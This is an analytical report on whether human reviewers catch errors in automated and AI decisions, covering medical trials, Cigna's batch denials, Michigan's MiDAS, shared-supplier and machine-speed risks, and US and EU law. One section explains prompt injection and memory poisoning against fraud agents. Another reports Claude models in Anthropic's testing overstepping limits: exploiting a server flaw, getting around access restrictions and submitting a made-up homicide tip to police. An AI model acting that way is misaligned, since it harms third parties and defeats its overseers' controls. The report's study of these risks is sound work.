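The closest experiment in banking is from a master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, in which Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a bank in the country of Georgia. Each did two tasks with a language model and two without. The four tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for bad news about a company, and checking the background of a person who wanted to open an account.

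With AI, the average task took 13.8 minutes instead of 28.5, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%. But Bagashvili didn't plant any errors in the AI's output or report how often it was wrong. The remaining 16% inaccuracy could come from AI mistakes that the staff accepted, their own mistakes, or both. Two of the four tasks involved foreign-language documents, where a language model has an obvious advantage over someone who can't read the language.

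*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a smaller study of 14 analysts at two securities regulators who were looking for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts who received AI-written evidence reports detected 28 percentage points more of these companies and worked 43% faster, with no significant difference in false positives. This study, too, measured how much good AI output helps, so it doesn't show how well analysts resist bad output.

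Researchers ran experiments on payment fraud before AI agents existed. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes one in which professional analysts accepted or declined real payments that a scoring model was unsure about, using the payment data, the score and an explanation of it. Analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) gave two reasons why such tests may overstate how well reviewers perform. One said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were far fewer transactions to review. Another double-checked the explanations but expected to work faster after coming to trust them.

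There is even less evidence for agents that investigate fraud. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluates such an agent without a user study and warns that a written rationale is not a proxy for the quality of a decision. A bank that says its analysts catch the agent's mistakes is therefore relying on its own unpublished tests, if it has any, or on evidence from medicine.

### Do explanations and citations help?

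Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing how confident the system is and teaching users how it reasons. There is little experimental support for the second, even though it seems sensible that a reviewer who can see the system's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an agent that searches medical texts and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

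The citations made a large difference when the physician and CORA disagreed.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians resisted nearly all the wrong advice when the citations looked unhelpful, but gave up a right answer about two times in three when the citations looked helpful. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. An investigator could make the same mistake with the bank records that an agent cites.

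The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control how convincing the citations were. Some physicians may have rated CORA's citations generously because they had already decided it was right. Other experiments suggest the same effect, though. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help for people labelling items. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and judgment together cut the odds of a correct label by about 54% compared with no help. Showing only its judgment had no statistically significant effect.

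*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites two relevant studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to predictions about income and reoffending didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the predictions.

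### Confidence ratings, warnings and judging first

The evidence for confidence ratings is better, at least when the ratings come from an independent source. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases. All could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

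The rating may work less well in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three other models were not particularly likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A model's confidence in its own answer seems even less useful, since every psychiatric emergency underrated in the chatbot test came with high confidence.

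Warnings can also help. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples for a made-up disease with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced how much of the bias they picked up. The setting was fictional, and warnings may lose their effect on someone who sees them 80 times a day.

Another option is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did this and still gave up 23 right answers, so it isn't enough by itself. In a trial by Everett and colleagues that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second. Judging first does leave a record of what the person thought, so a hospital or bank can count how often its staff gave up a right answer after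 seeing the machine's. But someone must work through every case without help, which uses up much of the time that the machine was supposed to save.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

These measures don't help if the reviewer never opens the file. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that Cigna had used for more than a decade. It is simpler than a scoring model. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it accepts each test or procedure, and software flags claims that don't match. According to internal documents and former employees, the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One doctor recalled that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

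The documents show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 70 people.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged.

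Nobody read the files because a proper review was too expensive. An ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, probably less than a proper review would have cost, so the denials saved money only because the doctors spent almost no time on them.

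Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims, but he defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

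Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that on 30 March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which left two named plaintiffs.

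By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed new deadlines in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August. The plaintiffs would have until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to reply. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the batch denials were lawful.

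### What does a signature prove?

A doctor signed van Terheyden's denial letter. Her signature showed that she accepted responsibility for the decision, but not that she had opened his file, had time to read it or would have reached the same conclusion alone. An average review time of 1.2 seconds is too short for reviewers to have properly read most files. A longer average wouldn't prove that they judged the cases independently, because a reviewer can spend five minutes on a case and still adopt the machine's answer. Medicare's WISeR trial also requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, yet at least one refusal was about the wrong part of the patient's spine.

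A person's involvement can still change how others treat a decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a large European savings bank sent customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. That is useful if the banker checked the advice, but customers' trust is misplaced if she only signed it.

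### How much can a reviewer reduce errors?

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of those errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. With machine error rate e, catch rate c and wrongful overturn rate w,

final error rate = e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·w = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%.

The reviewer cuts errors from 500 to 295, or from 5% to about 3%. The benefit shrinks quickly when the workload grows.

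| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 60% | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| Catches 30% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Catches 10% | 50 | 95 | 545 |
| Reviews one case in five carefully, accepts the rest | 60 | 19 | 459 |

The last row describes a reviewer who gets 400 cases a day and needs six minutes to review each one carefully. She has time for 80 in an eight-hour day, so she accepts the machine's decisions on the other 320 without checking them. All 400 decisions carry her name, but their error rate is 4.6%, hardly better than the machine's.

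If the machine errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who overturns 1% of its correct decisions must catch at least 19% of its errors to avoid making the results worse. If the machine improves and errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors will fix 60 in every 10,000 cases but introduce 99. The bank may still want her to review the cases if the 99 are unnecessary escalations and the 60 are missed crimes.

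### People working alone make mistakes too

An insurer or bank can reply that its staff made many mistakes before they used the machine. If, for example, unaided reviewers got 8% of cases wrong, even the overworked reviewer with a 4.6% error rate would be a clear improvement, and it would be unfair to compare her with a perfect reviewer.

The experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows this comparison with real data. The figures imply the following results for the 736 answers.

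| | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 | 29% |
| CORA alone | 92 | 12.5% |
| Physicians with CORA | 128 | 17% |

The physicians were much more accurate with CORA than without it, but CORA alone was more accurate still. They gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%). But they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, usually because they kept their own first answer. Ignoring good advice therefore caused more errors than automation bias, since wrong advice replaced a right answer only 17 times.

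The result doesn't show that CORA should treat patients alone, because these were multiple-choice questions for which it had found enough relevant text, and clinicians don't get four possible answers to choose from. But it fits the earlier trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, in which physicians with a language model didn't automatically do better than the model alone. The reviewers of default judgments did do better, so the pattern isn't universal.

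A bank can justify buying an agent by showing that its analysts make fewer mistakes with it than without it. If the bank also tells its regulator that the analysts are a safeguard against the agent's errors, it needs to show that analysts using the agent make fewer mistakes than the agent would alone. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians made fewer mistakes with the machine's help than without it, but no fewer than the machine made alone.

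## What risks come from making these judgments at machine speed?

Software can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and staff then take much longer to undo the results. In Michigan, a computer system wrongly accused about 20,000 people of unemployment fraud over 22 months. Other risks, such as many banks making the same error because they share a supplier, are still mostly predictions. Delays also cause harm, because thieves can move stolen money before anyone opens the case, and patients can get worse while they wait.

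### How much damage before anyone notices?

The number of people harmed before a correction is roughly

decisions per hour × error rate × hours until someone stops the system.

Suppose a payment company's software screens 50,000 payments an hour, and a faulty update makes it wrongly block 2% of them. If staff take six hours to notice and remove the update, the software blocks 6,000 legitimate payments (50,000 × 0.02 × 6). If an employee needs ten minutes to reverse each block, the repair takes 1,000 staff hours, or a week's work for 25 people. An employee who screened ten payments an hour with the same error rate would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, to wrongly block as many.

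A smaller fault can do more damage than a larger one because people take longer to notice it. The times in this table are invented, but complaints about a large fault usually arrive sooner.

| Share wrongly blocked | Customers blocked per hour | Time to notice | Total blocked | Staff hours to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 15 minutes | 2,500 | 417 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 6 hours | 6,000 | 1,000 |
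| 0.1% | 50 | 3 weeks | 25,200 | 4,200 |

A company can limit the damage by trying an update on a small share of payments first and by letting staff stop it quickly. Faults that let fraud through can last much longer, particularly in screening for money laundering, where no customer has a reason to complain.

### One error in every case

A faulty rule or scoring model makes the same error in every case that fits, and running it again gives the same answer. Human analysts make different mistakes from one another. For example, one misreads dates and another is too suspicious of restaurants, so a colleague who reviews the case has a fair chance of catching the error.

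A uniform error does have one advantage over the mistakes an analyst makes when she is tired, which nobody can list. Staff can list every case the faulty version of the software decided, and perhaps reverse the decisions in bulk, but only after they have found the fault and know which version had it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. MiDAS followed programmed rules and was not an AI agent.

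Suppose a worker says she lost her job on 10 March, but her employer recorded the date as 24 March. She may have claimed two weeks of benefits dishonestly, or one of them may have entered the wrong date. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), when MiDAS handled conflicting information about an important fact, it could stop the worker's payments and open an issue that established an overpayment and fraud penalties. It also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and find out whether she had intended to mislead the agency.

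The questionnaire mattered because fraud depends on intent, and two conflicting records show only that at least one is wrong. If she never received it, the agency had little evidence of intent. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

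MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 residents in that time. If those 20,000 false accusations are the wrong findings from the state review, the review covered about 40% of the flagged cases.

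Open Minds also gives a 92% error rate from an audit in February 2016, based on judges upholding fraud findings in only 8% of appeals. As in the nH Predict lawsuit, appeals are a poor basis for an error rate. The 93% figure is better evidence because the state re-examined the findings.

People had some involvement in about 28,000 further fraud findings. The agency was still reviewing these when Government Technology reported that their error rate was lower, "though still significant". This suggests human involvement helped but was not enough. How much it helped is unclear, because the cases may have differed and "some human involvement" could mean anything from reading the file to approving a finished decision. Bridge Michigan later put the total at 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to pay money back.

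MiDAS was slow by the standards of payment screening. It made 20,000 false accusations over 675 days, or about 30 a day, while the payment company with the faulty update would block 30 honest customers in less than two minutes. Most of the damage came from the very high error rate and the agency's failure to stop the system for nearly two years. Automation also let the agency reopen old files on a large scale, and MiDAS decided cases going back to 2007.

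The people accused then had to wait for human judges. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). It had begun to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS started. Someone who attended the hearings told the station that people took time off work to defend themselves and had their cases dropped when they arrived. The agency said it generally agreed with the auditor's findings and was making changes. Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

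### When many banks use the same supplier

MiDAS harmed people in one state, but a faulty model that many banks bought from the same supplier could affect customers at all of them at once.

If banks use the same screening model, a single error could leave a customer with no card that works. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 1% of honest payments, and a customer has a card from each. If the banks' errors are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse her payment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they share a model that flags something about her, such as a recent move abroad, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

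The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, warns in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that common models, data or infrastructure can make institutions behave alike. Its main concern, however, is that they might all sell the same assets in a crisis. Suppliers may also change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A bank that tested an agent in March may be running it on a different model by May, and its test results would no longer apply.

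Some companies already share suppliers. UnitedHealth and Humana both used naviHealth, and Mastercard scores payments for many banks. But the Financial Stability Board's warnings about language models are mostly projections. In October 2025, it found that financial institutions appeared to be adopting generative AI cautiously, with "apparently limited use for critical functions" (quoted in QA Financial). Regulators might miss early signs of trouble because they were still at an "early stage" of tracking these risks and lacked data on suppliers and correlated behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

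Use has grown since then. The Asian Banker reports that the Singaporean bank DBS has begun building controls for agents that help prepare credit memos and serve customers. JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could work alone for hours, although its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents weren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

If an outage at a shared supplier stops its fraud scores from arriving, each bank has to fall back on cruder rules, approve payments without a score or refuse them. In an August letter published by the Financial Stability Board (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for critical suppliers to be resilient and warned that the most advanced AI models could increase cyber risk.

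Sharing a supplier also has benefits. If the supplier detects a new type of fraud at one bank, it can protect the others the same day. Separate systems would be less likely to fail together, but each bank might detect the fraud only after losing money to it.

### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose a review team can handle 2,000 cases a day and normally receives 1,800. A new rule then adds 20,000 flags in one day. The team has only 200 reviews a day to spare, so it needs 100 working days to clear the backlog. If reviewers spend half as long on each case, they can clear it in about nine days, but they will probably miss more of the software's mistakes.

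Michigan's unemployment agency had a much larger surge during the pandemic. Between January 2020 and December 2022, it recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had made no payments in nearly 80% of the roughly 800,000 investigations still open. The closure rate implies about 570,000 open investigations, so the figures may count cases differently. Some of the unpaid claims probably came from impostors, but others may have come from people who had lost their jobs and needed the money.

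The agency also recorded 300,000 fraud referrals in the same period and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, or about 400 every working day. Enough reviewers can therefore clear a large number of cases, though these figures don't show how carefully they worked.

### Criminals who learn from instant answers

An instant decision is convenient for honest customers, but it also tells a criminal immediately whether an attempt has worked. Suppose software wrongly approves 2% of fraudulent attempts. If a criminal makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

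1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

Software can answer 100 attempts by a criminal within minutes. If the criminal had to wait a day for a person to answer each one before trying again, the same attempts would take more than three months. Real attempts aren't independent. The software may refuse them all for the same reason, or the criminal may learn from each refusal and succeed more than 2% of the time.

Criminals already do this in card testing, and the Texas laboratory that CMS was watching adapted in a similar way after CMS denied its claims. The Financial Stability Board also warns of evasion, in which an attacker makes small, hard-to-detect changes to data so that a model gives the wrong answer.

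Banks can also use speed for defence. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent continuously looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to stop them. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect, and can keep up because it checks rules instead of individual payments. But the bank processes millions of payments a day, so one bad rule that the team misses could affect many customers.

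### Software on both sides

When doctors use AI to write treatment requests and insurers use AI to review them, each side can create more work for the other. In the Texas part of Medicare's WISeR trial, the initial approval rate was 62%. An insurer with that rate would receive each request an average of 1.6 times (1/0.62) if software resubmitted every refused request until the insurer approved it and each attempt had the same chance of success.

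| For 1,000 treatment requests | 62% approved each time | 50% approved each time |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions if nobody resubmits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Submissions if software always resubmits | 1,613 | 2,000 |
| Refusals to review if nobody resubmits | 380 | 500 |
| Refusals to review if software always resubmits | 613 | 1,000 |

If a clinician must confirm each refusal, automatic resubmission gives clinicians at least 60% more refusals to review. An insurer that responds by becoming stricter further increases its own workload. In practice, an unchanged request would often get the same answer, so the sender's software would have to add documents or change the wording to get a different one.

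This spiral is still a forecast. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, and hospitals can already use AI to write requests and appeals, but that doesn't show how much of the growth in requests and appeals comes from software responding to software.

### Invented evidence and hidden instructions

AI agents bring further risks because they write text, read documents from outsiders and choose their own actions. The Financial Stability Board lists "seemingly plausible but incorrect outputs" among the risks for financial institutions. In Torres and colleagues' test on money-laundering alerts, 2% of the best system's citations were invalid. At that rate, a bank's agent that wrote 1,000 reports a day with 25 citations each would produce 500 invalid citations daily.

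An invented fact can also spread from one case to another. If an analyst approves a report in March that wrongly links a company to a money launderer, an agent that looks up past cases may retrieve that report in June as evidence against one of the company's customers. The agent's report on the customer would cite a real document in the bank's files, so checking that the cited document exists would not catch the error.

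Hostile text in case files is another risk. A language model receives both its instructions and the case documents as text, and it can't always tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider puts a sentence in an invoice, a payment reference or a medical record that the model may treat as an instruction. A human reader would probably find the sentence odd, if it were visible. Attackers may also plant false information in the store of documents an agent consults. The Financial Stability Board calls this memory poisoning, and it can influence many later cases.

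Agents used by fraud investigators are especially exposed to hostile instructions, because the people under investigation write some of the documents the agents read. A scoring model that reads only amounts and dates can't follow a written instruction, although criminals can still try to evade it. The danger is greater if the agent can close alerts or release payments, because the same hostile text could work on every case that contains it until someone notices. If the agent only drafts reports, an attacker would have to mislead the analyst as well.

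The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps in a task and go wrong in any of them. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, a task of 300 steps has a 26% chance of at least one. As banks use more agents, people can't realistically watch each step as it happens, so the Board suggests that another AI system may have to help monitor them. That system could miss an error that it is also prone to make.

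### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent can also take actions nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where its Claude models did this on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

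In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, Claude reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude claimed in the tip to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Claude had seen nothing, and the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

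Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A bank that gives an agent a list of forbidden actions could leave a similar gap. It might bar the agent from moving money but not from emailing customers, and an email that mentioned a suspicious activity report would break the law.

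Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Detection therefore took 72 days, and notification took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

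Anthropic had a complete record of what the model did, but a log can't help catch a problem until someone reads it. A review that began in July uncovered most of the cases. It started with cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off, and Anthropic only later widened it to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. A bank that keeps a full log of its agent's actions could take just as long to find a mistake if nobody checks the log routinely.

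All these incidents took place during Anthropic's testing and internal use, not at a bank or hospital. Sending a model to random websites is also a much looser task than asking it to investigate one alert. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred, so nobody can use the report to estimate how often a bank's agent would overstep.

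Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This tendency matters for casework because an investigation agent will often lack permission to see a record or fail to find one, and it should then report the gap. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and that it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but that doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of action.

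### What waiting costs

A bank could avoid many of these risks by having a person decide every case, but some harm happens before a person can act. Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000 fraudulent instant transfers a day, averaging $500, and employees open each alert an hour after it arrives. If the transfers go through in the meantime, most of the money will be gone. Software that immediately holds 80% of these transfers could save up to $400,000 a day.

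If the software also holds 5,000 honest transfers for an hour each, the bank saves $80 for every hour that an honest customer waits. Many customers might accept that, but perhaps not one who would lose a house because of a late deposit. The bank would also have to review 5,800 held transfers a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 120 full-time employees, and with fewer employees the delay would grow beyond an hour.

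A few years after its MiDAS system falsely accused claimants of fraud, Michigan's unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent pandemic claims, according to the Detroit Free Press. The agency says it had not programmed MiDAS to stop payments and set fraud penalties in the same way for issues unique to the CARES Act, the federal pandemic relief law. The enormous number of claims under new programmes may also have contributed to the losses, so it is unclear whether automatic stops would have prevented them. If the stops had been as inaccurate as those of 2013 to 2015, they would also have cut off many people with valid claims.

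The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that banks may be less able to detect fraud if they don't adopt AI. The Global Financial Markets Association (2026), an industry group, welcomed that point and asked the board not to turn its suggested practices into detailed rules. The association's members would benefit from looser rules, but the point about fraud is sound because criminals can use AI whether or not banks do.

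Waiting can also harm patients, as it harmed Michael Edgerly, the retired mailman whose injection WISeR delayed. If a hospital switched off faulty software that flags urgent scans, most patients with urgent scans would wait longer.

Switching off a fraud system is also risky. If the payment company with the faulty update turned off all its fraud checks for six hours, it would stop blocking honest customers, but 300,000 payments would go through unchecked, including 300 frauds if 0.1% of them were fraudulent. Going back to the previous version would avoid both problems, if the company had kept it ready to run.

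## What do laws and regulators require people to decide?

In much of US health insurance, a clinician must review or make the decision before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. No comparable US rule appears to require a person to close a money-laundering alert or decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. Bank regulators hold the bank responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme but largely let the bank choose how to run it. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and, where it allows them, often lets the person affected ask for human intervention.

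| Decision | What people must do |
|---|---|
| A Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as unnecessary | A clinician with relevant expertise reviews the case first |
| A California insurer refuses care as unnecessary | A qualified clinician makes the decision |
| A US employer's self-funded health plan refuses care as unnecessary | The plan consults a clinician if the patient appeals |
| An EU bank makes a fully automated decision with serious effects on a customer | Where the law allows such a decision, a person usually has to reconsider it on request |
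| An EU hospital uses AI for emergency triage | Trained staff must be able to override it, once the AI Act's duties apply |
| A US bank closes a money-laundering alert | Nothing specific, but the bank must run an effective programme |

### Denials that need a clinician

If a Medicare Advantage insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, federal regulations require a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the type of care requested to review it first. The insurer must also consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

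In February 2024, CMS explained that under these rules insurers may use an algorithm to help with a coverage decision, but may not rely on data from a large group of other patients instead of the patient's own circumstances. In an example that closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict, CMS says a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending nursing care. If the tool predicts 17 days, the insurer still has to establish on day 17 that the patient no longer qualifies. The rules don't stop the insurer from using the prediction to choose when to check, which is how UnitedHealth says its coordinators use it.

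Several states have gone further by restricting the software itself. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The state already required a clinician to make medical-necessity denials before it passed the law. Other states followed with different wording.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
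| California | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, and insurers report on its use in refusals |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each refusal |

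The differences between state laws matter when a clinician accepts a software recommendation. Suppose software marks a request for a knee scan "criterion not met", and a doctor agrees after a quick look. In Nebraska, the insurer can argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the refusal. In Texas, a patient could argue that the software made the decision in part, even though a doctor signed it.

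Read literally, California's ban on delay might cover a common design in which software approves most requests at once and sends the rest to a queue for human review. Patients in the queue wait longer because of how the software assessed their medical need. But clinicians can't review every request instantly, so the insurer could reply that the delay comes from human review, which the law requires.

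### What the clinician has to do besides sign

California requires the clinician to be competent to evaluate the specific medical issue, and to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, can't have done this review. Arizona's medical directors must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI agent.

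These requirements go well beyond a signature, but they are difficult to enforce using the denial letter alone. None of the five states sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how often clinicians reject the software's assessment. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated systems at any time, and California requires insurers to keep their tools open to inspection. Inspectors could therefore ask for the records behind a signature, if the insurer has kept them.

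The laws also mostly concern medical necessity, so an insurer may not need a clinician to lower a billing code or reject a claim for missing paperwork. Texas expressly lets insurers use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. If an insurer's software holds a doctor's payments because her billing looks fraudulent, the Texas ban on automated refusals probably does not protect her, even though she may lose much more than the cost of one refused scan.

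### Patients the state laws don't cover

Many large US employers pay for their workers' care and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. These self-funded plans cover more than half of workers with employer health insurance, and federal law generally prevents states from regulating them as insurance. Medicare Advantage is also largely outside state control. Two Californians with the same illness and cards from the same insurer can therefore have different rights.

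Federal claims rules require employer health plans to consult a suitable health professional when a patient appeals a denial that depended on medical judgment. That professional can't be someone the plan consulted for the original denial. The rules don't expressly require a clinician for the first denial, so they mainly guarantee human review to patients who appeal.

President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a national framework to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. Even if Congress passed a broad ban on state AI laws, the insurance laws might remain in place. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't override a state law that regulates insurance unless the federal law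 specifically relates to insurance.

States can also fall back on rules that have little to do with AI. California could defend its older rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care as unnecessary. That rule would apply whether the insurer used a language model, a scoring model or an untrained clerk.

### A human on request in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person doesn't object.

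An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them. The conditions are stricter for health data.

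European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a machine's result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement.

### When a score is already the decision

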